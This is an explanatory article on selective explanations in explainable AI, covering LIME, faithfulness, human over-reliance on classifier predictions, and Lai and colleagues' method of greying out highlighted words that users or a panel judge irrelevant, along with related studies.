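# Selective explanations: showing users only the model's reasons they consider relevant

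## Model explanations, over-reliance and how people select reasons

A selective explanation of an AI system's prediction shows or emphasises only some of the model's reasons, chosen by a stated standard. Reasons here are the parts of the input that affected the model's output, such as words in a text or entries on a loan application. One possible standard is relevance, meaning a person's judgment that a feature should affect the decision, whether or not the model used it. Researchers turned to selection because people who saw ordinary explanations often still accepted the AI's mistakes. In some experiments, they did so more readily than people who saw no explanation.

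Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, asked participants to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a small text classifier. One review concerns a solo by the young singer Deanna Durbin. Its writer complains about 1930s microphones and calls the film a cheap teaser, but ranks the singing among the greatest performances of the century. The classifier labelled this clearly positive review negative. The explanation highlighted the ten words that most influenced the classifier's output. Blue words pushed towards "positive", red words pushed towards "negative", and darker shades marked a stronger push. The red words included "this" and "to". Participants had to accept or overrule the classifier's label.

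A careful reader might take those two words as a warning, since neither has anything to do with whether the writer liked the film, but a hurried reader might see a lot of red and agree with the model.

### How LIME produces the highlights

The coloured words are a feature-based explanation, which shows how much each part of the input pushed the model towards a particular prediction. Several algorithms produce such explanations. Lai and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs.

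For a text, LIME makes many copies, each with a random selection of the words removed, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a much simpler linear model to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The linear model has one weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words present, and these weights are the explanation.

In symbols, let *x* be the original review, *z* an altered copy, and *z′* the same copy written as ones and zeros for words present and absent. Let *f* be the classifier and *g* the linear model. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

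Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

*D* is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. A cap on the number of words with non-zero weights keeps the result short enough to read. Suppose the classifier gives the Durbin review a 70% chance of being negative, and that chance is about 15 points lower for nearby copies without the word "cheap" than for otherwise similar copies with it. "Cheap" then receives a weight of roughly 0.15 towards "negative".

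The weights describe the classifier only for texts similar to this review. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if the classifier behaves very irregularly even there, there may be no linear model that describes it well. The random draws also cause problems. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty, which a user who sees only the coloured words cannot know about.

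LIME is also slow because every explanation requires many runs of the classifier. For one large image network, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per prediction. Long computation times like this motivated an unrelated technique that is also called selective explanations. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) starts with models that quickly approximate feature scores, detects the cases where the approximation is inaccurate, and uses extra computation to improve them. The technique selects cases that need a better explanation and doesn't consider what users find relevant.

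### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a faithful explanation looks absurd. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not help it classify messages from anywhere else. The absurd explanation is valuable because it gives the reader a reason to distrust a model with an excellent test score.

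Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used explanations that were plausible but not faithful. They found no automated method that could explain an AI's answers to logic questions from the American law-school admission test, so they prepared a short supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, using a preparation book for the correct ones. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants read a competent defence of it that had no connection to anything the model had computed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), summing up earlier experiments, notes that users who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible-sounding ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

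Selection can make an explanation look more sensible while leaving out part of what influenced the classifier. Deleting "this" and "to" from the Durbin explanation would do both.

### Over-reliance and the evidence for it

A person who receives a prediction can agree or disagree with it, and the prediction can be right or wrong. Lai and colleagues name the four outcomes as follows.

| | AI prediction correct | AI prediction wrong |
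|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | Appropriate agreement | Over-reliance |
| Person disagrees | Under-reliance | Appropriate disagreement |

Over-reliance is measured as the share of wrong AI predictions that a person accepts. Someone who sees ten wrong predictions and accepts four has an over-reliance of 40%.

A person may agree with a wrong prediction because the AI misled them or because they would have made the same mistake alone, and the measure does not distinguish the two. Raees and Papangelis (2026) discuss this problem in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Twenty of the experiments therefore had participants answer first, then see the AI's advice and have the chance to revise. The problem matters less when an experimenter assigns people to explanations at random, since both groups should make much the same mistakes on their own.

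Researchers expected explanations to reduce over-reliance, and several early experiments found that people made better decisions with them. Bansal and colleagues noticed that, in the earlier studies they tabulated, the AI alone was more accurate than either people alone or people working with the AI. Participants in such studies can improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not they have good reason to. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which blind agreement would not improve accuracy. They chose 50 beer reviews, 50 book reviews and 20 law-school questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on the reviews, 65% on the questions). They recruited 1,626 people, with around 100 completing each version of each task. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, but no explanation.

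Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, participants scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when the interface also highlighted the words behind the predicted label. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of over-reliance because these two effects can cancel out. The AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right and 8 wrong, so a gain of one percentage point on the reviews it got right is enough to offset a loss of five points on those it got wrong.

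On the book reviews, by contrast, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 5% higher with explanations than without. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews were obvious to a human reader, and that participants, who were told after each review whether they had been right, came to discount its advice. About 30% of participants on the book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions.

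In one version of this experiment's review tasks, a researcher replaced the LIME highlights with short, convincing phrases picked by hand. More participants on the beer reviews found these explanations useful (53% against 38%), but their decisions were not significantly better. This is a reason to doubt that making explanations more agreeable would cure over-reliance. Participants also wrote comments afterwards. Of those the researchers coded, 138 mentioned using the explanations, 29 described skimming the text with their help, and only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

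Later evidence is more mixed. Raees and Papangelis say that studies have often reported over-reliance as a result of explanations, but their summary of interventions lists feature-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance, based on two studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles. The comparison between AI advice with explanations and AI advice alone included 7,706 participants. Explanations added a small gain on average, and studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag measured overall task performance, so this small average could also hide opposite effects for right and wrong predictions.

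*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. In the study, 200 participants classified prices with an AI's help, and only some of them saw feature-based explanations. The study measured how often participants abandoned a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and transparency was directly associated with fewer of these switches. But transparency also raised people's trust in the AI's competence and shifted their sense of responsibility towards the AI, and both changes were associated with more switches. If both effects are real, the net effect of an explanation could easily differ between tasks.

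Results for written explanations, the kind that current language models produce, are also mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not measurably reduce how often they overrode wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, while their confidence went up.

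Explanations tend to make people agree with a model more, and this sometimes leads them to miss errors they would otherwise have caught. There is little sign that ordinary feature-based explanations reliably help people catch more errors. These claims are better supported than the general rule that explanations cause over-reliance, which is too strong.

### How people select reasons

Lai and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, attribute much of this over-reliance to the effort of checking explanations. Comparing ten coloured words with a long review takes attention, and people without the time or motivation fall back on the rule of thumb that a system that gives explanations is probably trustworthy. They cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of working through an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. If this is right, people are more likely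 to read an explanation that takes less work, which gives them a better chance of noticing a mistake.

The paper bases its idea of an easier explanation on how people explain things to one another. It starts from Miller's survey of the social sciences, written for AI researchers, which attributes three properties to human explanations. They are contrastive, in that they address why one thing happened and not another. They are social, in that they are part of an exchange between particular people. They are also selective. The full chain of causes behind an event is usually too long to take in (a fatal car accident can have a few dozen events in its chain), so the explainer mentions only a few.

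According to Lai and colleagues, Hilton and Slugoski showed that people's explanations tend to include abnormal conditions and omit commonplace ones. After a highway crash, for example, people will mention the unexpected lane change but not that the car was going 75 miles an hour, although the speed may have been just as necessary to the outcome. Other psychologists found that people prioritize deliberate actions and causes that someone could have controlled. People also select reasons by relevance, the criterion Lai and colleagues used for the film reviews.

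Selecting reasons by relevance and selecting them by abnormality can give opposite results. For the Durbin review, selecting by relevance would drop "this" and "to" because they have no bearing on whether the writer enjoyed the film. Selecting by abnormality would pick those two words first because they are the oddest part of the explanation. It is unclear which would better help someone check for errors.

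Malle's theory divides explaining into two processes: gathering all the reasons that could account for something, and communicating them to somebody while managing the impression they make. Lai and colleagues draw on this theory to argue that existing methods of explaining AI handle the first process and largely neglect the second. LIME does shorten its list of reasons, but it selects them by their weight in the model, without regard to who will read them. Lai and colleagues' framework tries to add the communicating step by predicting which words a user would consider relevant and greying out the others.

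They acknowledge a weakness in the analogy with human explanation. People who explain an opinion usually want the listener to accept it, and they seldom try to help the listener find flaws in their reasoning. Someone checking an AI's verdict, however, needs explanations that look bad when the verdict is bad. Human habits of explanation are a good guide to what users will find easy to follow, but only experiments can settle whether imitating them lowers over-reliance.

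## How a user's judgments of relevance are collected, predicted and applied

In Lai and colleagues' method, people first look at a small sample of cases and judge which features ought to matter. A second model, separate from the classifier, then learns from those judgments to predict which features of a new case the user would probably consider relevant, and the interface plays down the rest of the explanation. Lai and colleagues call this second model a belief prediction model. It predicts the user's view of individual features, not what the user will decide.

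The user's judgments change only how the explanation is displayed. The classifier keeps making the same predictions for the same reasons, so objecting to a bad reason does not stop the classifier from using it. By contrast, other researchers have used people's feedback on explanations to retrain the model itself. Because selective explanations leave the model unchanged and can work on the output of any algorithm that scores features, they are easy to add to an existing system.

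### Relevance, abnormality and changeability

Relevance is one of the framework's three standards for selecting reasons. It suits someone who has to make a decision with the AI's help, such as a shopper reading reviews or a loan officer assessing an applicant. Relevance depends on the task. An auditor checking a model for bias would want to see race, gender and possible stand-ins such as zip code, because these should not influence the predictions.

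Selecting by abnormality keeps the features that the recipient would find surprising. A designer could ask an engineer which features a classifier should not use, and the explanations would highlight those features wherever the classifier used them. Lai and colleagues also suggest this standard for sales analysts who hope to learn about factors they had never considered. Surprising factors help the analysts only if the model is right, so someone has to verify its reasoning first.

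Selecting by changeability keeps the features that the recipient can change. Someone whose loan application was rejected can make fewer credit inquiries but probably can't double their income, so an explanation should put the inquiries first. This criterion suits counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. Most algorithms find the smallest change by a mathematical measure of distance and don't account for how hard the change would be for the person.

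*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) replaced this distance with a personal one. In a pilot study, participants had often disagreed with a fixed set of weights for how hard each feature is to change. In the first session of the main study, participants chose between pairs of counterfactuals, and the researchers used these choices to learn separate weights for each person. This measure predicted which counterfactuals people would prefer with 84.37% accuracy, and matched their preferences 34% better than existing measures such as plain distance.

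Lai and colleagues tested only relevance. Their participants were making decisions, and the researchers expected explanations with mostly relevant words to be more intuitive.

### Whose judgments to use

Asking users for their own judgments, called self-input, tailors the selection to them, but they have to spend time on it before they get any help. In the film-review experiment, participants first had to work through ten reviews, and they rated the whole task as more mentally demanding than people who skipped this step did. The quality of the judgments also depends on how much users know and how much time they have, so busy or inexperienced users may get worse explanations.

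Panel input spares the user this work. A developer collects judgments once, from people similar to the users, and applies them to everyone. Lai and colleagues reused the judgments of the roughly 40 participants who had criticised the classifier's highlights in their first experiment, and took a majority vote on each word. They expect a much smaller panel to be enough. Only panel input significantly reduced over-reliance, although the two kinds of input were tested in separate experiments.

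A majority vote assumes that people largely agree about what is relevant, which may not be true. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked people from six demographic groups, balanced across age and ethnicity, to mark the reasons for their answers in sentiment and common-sense tasks, and found systematic disagreement between the groups. A panel recruited mostly from one group could therefore grey out words that members of another group rely on, without giving those users a say. Lai and colleagues also worry that a developer could deliberately choose a panel that misrepresents users.

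The remaining option is to ask domain experts, which makes sense when users don't know enough to say what matters. A trainee loan officer might learn from an experienced colleague's selection. Lai and colleagues think experts may be especially good at recognising features that a model has wrongly picked up, but they did not test this. Experts' time is usually expensive. Experts may also judge features relevant that a novice can't interpret. The explanation would then be shorter but no easier to follow.

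The best source of judgments depends partly on the standard of selection. People can probably agree that "masterpiece" matters in a film review, but they are less likely to agree on how hard it is to earn more money or move house. Lai and colleagues therefore doubt that a panel would be much use for selecting reasons by how easily a user could change them.

### Picking words or criticising the model's words

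The framework collects judgments on sample cases rather than asking abstract questions, because people often find it easier to explain their opinions with an example in front of them. It also asks for rough answers, because a person can say that "annoying" matters and "was" does not, but has no basis for giving "annoying" a score of 0.7.

Lai and colleagues compared two ways of collecting users' judgments of relevance. In the open-ended version, participants read each of the ten reviews and wrote down the words they considered important for judging its sentiment. In the critique version, participants saw the same reviews with the classifier's prediction and its ten highlighted words, and marked "agree" or "disagree" beside each word.

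Participants in the open-ended version supplied an average of 11.1 unique words, or about one per review. Those in the critique version approved an average of 51.9. Much of this difference is probably because ticking a box is quicker and easier than finding and typing a word.

The ten most common words in the open-ended group were also all positive or neutral, including "masterpiece", "enjoyable" and "heart", while the critique group's top ten included "annoying", "waste" and "worst". This imbalance affected the belief prediction models trained on the answers. The words that the open-ended group's models most often classified as irrelevant included "best" and "like", which plainly bear on whether somebody enjoyed a film.

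The critique group's models also produced odd results, with "bad", "no" and "not" among the ten words they rejected most often. Lai and colleagues conclude that critique gives more and better input. The numbers support the claim about quantity, but the evidence on quality is weaker because it consists of a few lists of words and some individual reviews.

Critique has its own bias because it only asks about words the classifier used. A participant who thinks "unforgettable" is the most important word in a review can't say so unless LIME highlighted it. This matters less for this method because the belief prediction model only has to sort words LIME has highlighted, and those are the words critique collects judgments on. Critique may also inflate the number of words judged relevant if some people agree with a highlight simply because the AI made it.

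The choice of sample reviews also matters. The classifier got eight of the ten right, close to its overall accuracy, so participants criticised only two explanations of wrong predictions. If the aim is to help people notice errors, a sample with more wrong predictions might teach the belief prediction model more about the words that accompany errors.

### From about 100 labels to a prediction for any word

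Lai and colleagues built the classifier from BERT, a language model already trained on general text, by adding a final layer to sort reviews into positive and negative. They trained it on only 200 reviews from a collection of 50,000 IMDb reviews, half of them positive. It classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly, at a time when the best systems reached almost 95%. They deliberately made it less accurate so that participants would have some mistakes to catch.

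LIME then supplied each review's ten highlighted words, and the interface coloured every occurrence of them.

To choose the ten sample reviews, they used SP-LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues' original LIME paper. It looks for a small set of cases whose explanations cover as many of the important words as possible. Each word *j* has an importance

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ |*W*ᵢⱼ|),

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight LIME gave the word in review *i*. SP-LIME picks reviews one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most importance from words not yet covered. A second review full of "excellent" and "boring" therefore adds little if the first had both. This gives the user a chance to judge words that will come up often later.

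Even so, most new reviews contain words the user has never judged. To handle these, the belief prediction model uses GloVe, a published set of word vectors. Each vector here is a list of 100 numbers, calculated from how often words appear near one another in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so the model can use a judgment about "wonderful" to predict one about "marvellous".

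The model itself is a logistic regression. Let *v*(*w*) be the vector for word *w*. The predicted probability that the user considers the word relevant is

P(relevant | *w*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *β* · *v*(*w*)))).

*β* is a list of 100 weights, one for each number in the vector, and *b* is a constant. Training sets these 101 values so that words the user approved get probabilities near 1 and words labelled irrelevant get probabilities near 0. The model ignores any word that GloVe doesn't contain.

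Lai and colleagues chose a model as simple as logistic regression because they had only about 100 labels per user. A large neural network could fit the labels for 100 words perfectly and still predict badly for new words. Logistic regression can only separate word vectors with one flat boundary, which limits how badly it can overfit.

Irrelevant words were harder to obtain. People in the open-ended version never named any, and the "disagree" marks in the critique version were unreliable because participants tended to disagree with any word that went against the review's overall sentiment. If an enthusiastic review called the effects "cheesy" and the classifier coloured the word red, many people would mark "disagree", even though "cheesy" is relevant to how the writer felt. The wording of the question encouraged this, because participants had to judge whether a word was an important indicator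 for the side shown by its colour, which combines relevance with direction.

The researchers therefore discarded the "disagree" marks. For examples of irrelevant words, they drew words at random from those the user had not selected in the sample reviews, taking as many as the user had approved. Most words in a review don't indicate its sentiment, so most of these draws are correct, but some are wrong. A user of the open-ended version who wrote down only "masterpiece" may also have found "best" relevant, but "best" could still enter the training data as an irrelevant word.

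This procedure makes the difference between the two ways of asking matter even more. If every unique word counts once, 51.9 approved words and an equal number of random words give about 104 training examples. The 11.1 words from the open-ended version give about 22, which is very few for fitting 101 values.

For the panel, the same procedure ran once, on the words that a majority of its members had approved, so every user saw the same selection for a given review.

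Lai and colleagues do not report how often the belief prediction model agreed with a user about a new word. This is a serious gap because, if self-input fails to help people, the reason could be that personal selection is a bad idea or that a model trained on so few words selects poorly.

### A worked example

The following review and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the user reads:

"This was supposed to be the dull sequel to a film I hated. Instead the cast is wonderful, and the last hour is so tense that I forgot my popcorn. Take a friend and see it."

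The classifier wrongly labels the review negative. In the table, a minus sign means the word pushed the prediction towards "negative". The interface keeps the colour of any word with a predicted relevance of at least 0.5.

| Word | LIME weight | Predicted relevance | Display before | Display after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | +0.17 | 0.94 | dark blue | dark blue |
| hated | −0.15 | 0.91 | dark red | dark red |
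| dull | −0.13 | 0.88 | dark red | dark red |
| this | −0.08 | 0.07 | red | grey |
| supposed | −0.07 | 0.31 | red | grey |
| to | −0.06 | 0.05 | red | grey |
| friend | +0.05 | 0.38 | light blue | grey |
| was | −0.04 | 0.06 | light red | grey |
| cast | +0.03 | 0.22 | light blue | grey |
| see | +0.02 | 0.18 | light blue | grey |

To predict the relevance of "dull", the model multiplies each of the 100 numbers in the word's vector by the matching weight, then adds up the products and the constant. If the total is 2.0, the predicted relevance is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.0)), or about 0.88.

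Selection reduces the number of coloured words the user has to consider from ten (six red and four blue) to three (two red and one blue). The weights and the prediction do not change.

### Hiding, greying out and marking

Systems can show the result in several ways, which differ in how much of the original explanation the user can recover. The most minimal display hides the rejected words altogether. In the example, the user would see "wonderful", "hated" and "dull", and could not tell this classifier from a better one that had used only those three words.

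Lai and colleagues greyed the words out. The user can still see that "this" and "to" affected the prediction, but not in which direction or how strongly, because grey replaces the red or blue. In the example, the user couldn't tell that four of the seven grey words pushed towards "negative", or that "this" counted four times as much as "see".

The third possibility is to keep the whole explanation and add a mark, such as an outline, to the words that the user would consider relevant. This makes the screen busier, and the user still has ten coloured words to look at. Lai and colleagues recommend this display when faithfulness is critical, for example in debugging.

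| Display | Can the user see which words the classifier used? | Can the user see their direction and strength? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide rejected words | Only the selected ones | Only for the selected ones |
| Grey out rejected words | Yes | Only for the selected ones |
| Mark selected words | Yes | Yes |

An interactive display could remove the need to choose just one of these. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-up explanations for a model that identifies birds in photographs. One version had a slider that hid or restored parts of the explanation according to their importance to the model. Twelve people said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. Another version left the explanation intact and showed extra labels when the user pointed at part of it, and participants significantly preferred this to a static picture.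 They were less happy with controls for editing the photograph, because editing it also changed the explanation.

The slider used the model's own weights to select what to show, regardless of what the user found relevant, but the same control would work for greyed-out words. A user could start with three coloured words and restore the colours of the other seven. But ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions, so the reasons to use sliders are comfort and control. The study was also small, and every participant had some academic or research affiliation.

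### Limits of filtering words one at a time

The belief prediction model gives a word the same relevance wherever it appears, because its input is only the word's vector, without the surrounding sentence. In the invented review, "hated" describes an earlier film and "dull" describes what the writer had expected, so a careful reader would consider both nearly irrelevant to whether the writer liked this film. The model keeps these two words in the explanation, though they are the most misleading, and greys out "supposed", the only highlighted word that hints at the problem.

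Lai and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest addressing it with word vectors that depend on context, which BERT already computes. These would help only if the training labels also depended on context, and users would have to judge more words for the model to learn the difference. Tables of data pose a similar difficulty, because a feature's effect often depends on its value and on other features. Lai and colleagues expect that collecting judgments about such data would take more sophisticated sampling.

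The method can remove words from LIME's list but never adds any. In the example, "tense" is good evidence that the writer enjoyed the last hour, but the classifier gave it too little weight for it to make the top ten. Even if the user considers the word highly relevant and the belief prediction model gives it a high score, the interface will never show it. When a classifier makes a mistake, the most useful thing to know is often that it failed to use an important word, but with this method the user has to discover that by reading the review.

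Lai and colleagues mention a display by Boggust and colleagues that could get round this by showing people's reasons in one colour and the model's in another. "Tense" would appear there as a word that mattered to the reader but not to the classifier. The display would no longer be a selection from the model's reasons, because it would add information the model never used, and the interface would have to make that difference clear.

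Filtering also carries over any faults in the original explanation. If LIME assigns a high weight to a word that had little effect on the classifier, and the word looks relevant, the filter will keep it. Lai and colleagues expect selection to help less when the original explanation is very unfaithful.

Human judgments can also be applied before a model is trained. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) used people's ratings of how understandable features are to help choose which features a model should use. Each model in its user study had only five features, and the explanations listed those that supported the prediction and those that counted against it. When every feature is understandable, there is less reason to leave any out of the explanation. However, this approach requires control over the model's training, and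 an understandable feature can still be irrelevant.

### Learning from choices between explanations

In the film-review method, users make judgments about words. In more recent work, people choose which of two explanations they prefer, and their choices are used to infer what they care about. This suits properties of an explanation, such as its length or the kind of reasoning it uses, that don't belong to any single feature of the input.

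*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Sudoku. An explanation of why a cell must contain a 6 consists of some numbers already in the grid (facts) and some of the puzzle's rules, such as that a particular row can't repeat a number. There are usually many valid explanations. Earlier methods picked the one with the fewest facts and rules, but this isn't always the clearest. In the paper's example, an explanation with eight facts and one rule is easier to follow than one with four facts and three rules.

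The method describes each explanation *y* by a list of counts *φ*(*y*), such as the number of facts or of row rules, and gives it a cost

*f*(*y*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *φ*ᵢ(*y*).

Lower costs are better, and the weights *w*ᵢ represent how much this user dislikes each ingredient. When the user chooses explanation *y*⁺ over *y*⁻, the weights change by the rule

*w* ← *w* + *η*(*φ*(*y*⁻) − *φ*(*y*⁺)),

where *η* controls the size of the change. Ingredients that the rejected explanation had more of become more costly.

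Take the two Sudoku explanations and start with a weight of 1 for both facts and rules. The short explanation costs 7 and the long one costs 9, so the program would show the short one. The user prefers the long one. With *η* set to 0.2, the weight for facts falls by 0.2 × 4 to 0.2, and the weight for rules rises by 0.2 × 2 to 1.4. The short explanation now costs 5 and the long one costs 3. (The real method uses more detailed counts and rescales them first, because otherwise the ingredients with the largest numbers would dominate.)

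Much of the paper concerns which pairs to show. An existing method, the Choice Perceptron, pairs the best explanation under the current weights with another good one that differs from it. After a few rounds the second explanation was often no better than the first in any respect, so the user's answer taught the program nothing. Foschini and colleagues' version, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to be better on at least one count. It also favours differences on counts that seem important or that earlier pairs have rarely tested, by giving count *i* the priority

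*u*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + 2√(log |*Q*| / *N*ᵢ).

|*Q*| is the number of pairs so far, *N*ᵢ is the number in which the two explanations differed on count *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of those in which the user chose the explanation with less of it. The square root is large for a count that few pairs have tested and shrinks as evidence comes in.

Thirty people tried MACHOP, a method that learns which explanations to choose, and then chose between its explanations and the smallest possible ones. After ten comparisons, participants picked the smallest explanation 52.2% of the time and the learned one 25.2% of the time, with no preference in the remaining cases. After 30 comparisons, they picked the learned explanation 70.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% for explanations learned by the Choice Perceptron. Another 20 comparisons made little further difference to MACHOP's results.

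Making thirty choices takes little effort, and the program needed only two or three seconds to produce each pair. The experiment was much more tiring, because each participant judged about 400 pairs, including those in the evaluation, over 45 to 90 minutes. It measured only which explanations people liked, not whether they solved puzzles better or noticed faulty reasoning.

In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for classifiers, whose predictions they explain with if-then rules. The user ranks a small set of candidate rules, and the program fits a function that scores each rule by adding up the values of its properties. The program then uses this function to select more rules. They report that the method can reconstruct preferences accurately from limited feedback and find useful rules that the user hadn't seen, which a filter on the words of one explanation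 can't do.

Learning from preferences is risky because people may prefer explanations that don't help them. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared explanations in ordinary language, maps of feature importance and decision trees. Participants preferred the language explanations and performed better with them than with the importance maps. But they made significantly fewer mistakes in a row with decision trees, which took them longer to read. A system that learned only from these preferences would have dropped the explanations that best helped participants recover from an error.

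### Language models as selectors and as stand-ins for the user

A language model can select reasons without training on the user's judgments. Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) did this in *iLLuMinaTE* for a system that predicts whether a student will pass an online course. They ran LIME or one of two counterfactual methods on the prediction, then gave a language model the results, the student's data and instructions drawn from a theory of human explanation. The model selected the reasons to mention, and a further prompt turned them into short feedback with advice.

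Two of the eight sets of instructions, those for abnormality and relevance, resemble standards in Lai and colleagues' framework but differ from them in important ways. The abnormality instructions also ask for causes that are recent and that the student can control, which brings in changeability. The relevance instructions tell the model to leave out what the student already knows, whereas Lai and colleagues' relevance standard keeps the words that match the user's own reasoning. A student who already knows that skipping quizzes is bad for her grade would see that reason under Lai and colleagues' standard but not under the instructions.

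In a study of 114 university students, participants preferred the language model's explanations to the plain ones 89.52% of the time. Each choice was between three of the language model's explanations and one plain one, so random choices would have favoured the language model 75% of the time. The explanations differed in wording, illustration and advice as well as in selection. Ratings did not differ significantly between the theories, which suggests that the standard of selection had little effect on what the students liked.

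Language models can also replace a panel. *LIME-LLM* (2026) used one to mark which words justify the sentiment of short texts, because the dataset lacked human markings. The researchers wrote 30 marked examples by hand, refined a prompt around them, and had the model highlight words in about 6,000 texts. They kept only the texts that the model labeled correctly. They used the highlights as reference data, but these could also train a belief prediction model, with far more examples than a person would have the patience to provide.

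The language model's judgments of relevance may differ from the users'. Jakobsen and colleagues compared people's reasons with those of 16 language models of the BERT generation and found that the models matched older and white annotators most closely. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found a different mismatch in newer models. People usually care less about price and more about quality when buying for pleasure than when buying for practical use. The study tested ten language models with various cues for the two situations. In 26% of the combinations of model and cue, the weights given to price and quality both shifted in the human direction. In 62% only one did, and in 12% neither did. A language model might therefore identify reasonably well which features matter in general but fail to predict how their relevance changes with the situation, which is also the weakness of judging words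 by a single vector.

Predicting the judgments of one particular person is harder still. *PrefDisco* (2025) gives language models the related task of finding out which attributes of an answer, such as its use of jargon, matter to a given user. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a language model to predict which features of an input an individual would judge relevant. The closest work predicts the reasons that particular people write for their answers.

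Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, used a dataset in which four people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a sentence to justify each answer. The researchers gave their model each person's identity and demographic details and trained it on roughly 375 answers per person. The better version of the model predicted the exact answer a person gave 92.4% of the time. The reasons it generated matched people's own much less closely, with an average similarity in meaning of about 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that someone's answer is a poor guide to the reasons they will give.

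Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied the same four people and first tested whether each person's reasons followed a consistent pattern. A simple classifier could identify which of the four had written a single answer and its justification 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 answers, it was right 96.4% of the time. People seem to have stable habits of reasoning, or at least of writing about their reasons, but these are hard to detect from a single example.

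They then tried to get small language models to imitate each person. Putting 50 of the person's past answers in the prompt helped a little. Training a separate version of the model on each person's answers worked better, and further training to favour that person's justification over another person's for the same answer usually improved the imitation again. They tested the imitations by having a larger language model pick which of the four people each one most resembled. It chose correctly 32.8% of the time for the best model, only slightly above the 25% expected by chance. On a second dataset, about whether two sentences mean the same thing, the figure was 56.0%.

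This took hundreds of written answers per person, and Chen and colleagues say that applying the method to someone with only a few examples remains an unsolved problem. A new user of selective explanations, who has just judged ten film reviews, has only a few examples.

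## Whether selected explanations help people catch wrong predictions

Lai and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether greying out irrelevant words changes people's decisions. In the first, each participant's own judgments determined which words were greyed out, and over-reliance did not fall significantly. In the second, a panel's judgments determined this, and over-reliance fell by almost 13 percentage points on randomly drawn reviews but not on the fixed set from the first experiment. This makes it hard to tell whether the panel or the choice of reviews caused the drop.

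### Self-input on twenty fixed reviews

For the first experiment, Lai and colleagues recruited 118 people through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. About 40 were the control group and saw the original LIME highlights. The other people first gave their own judgments on the ten sample reviews, half of them by writing down words and half by criticising highlights, and then saw selections based on those judgments.

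All participants judged the same 20 new reviews, which reduced the random variation between them. The researchers drew the reviews at random from the test set, but made sure that half were positive and that the classifier was wrong about half. An ordinary sample of 20 would have contained about three wrong predictions, too few to measure over-reliance precisely.

The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09), in how often they agreed with the classifier (p = 0.06) or in over-reliance (p = 0.06). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and values below 0.05 are conventionally called significant. The group that had written down words had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance, so if that pattern is real, selection did some harm.

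Participants liked the selective explanations anyway. In a survey at the end, both self-input groups rated the AI's information as more helpful than the control group did. They also agreed more strongly that the AI had made the task easier, and said they would be more comfortable using it to choose films. They felt they understood better how the AI made its predictions, although the difference was borderline for the group that had written down words (p = 0.05). But both groups found the whole task more mentally demanding. They finished the 20 main reviews somewhat faster than the control group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

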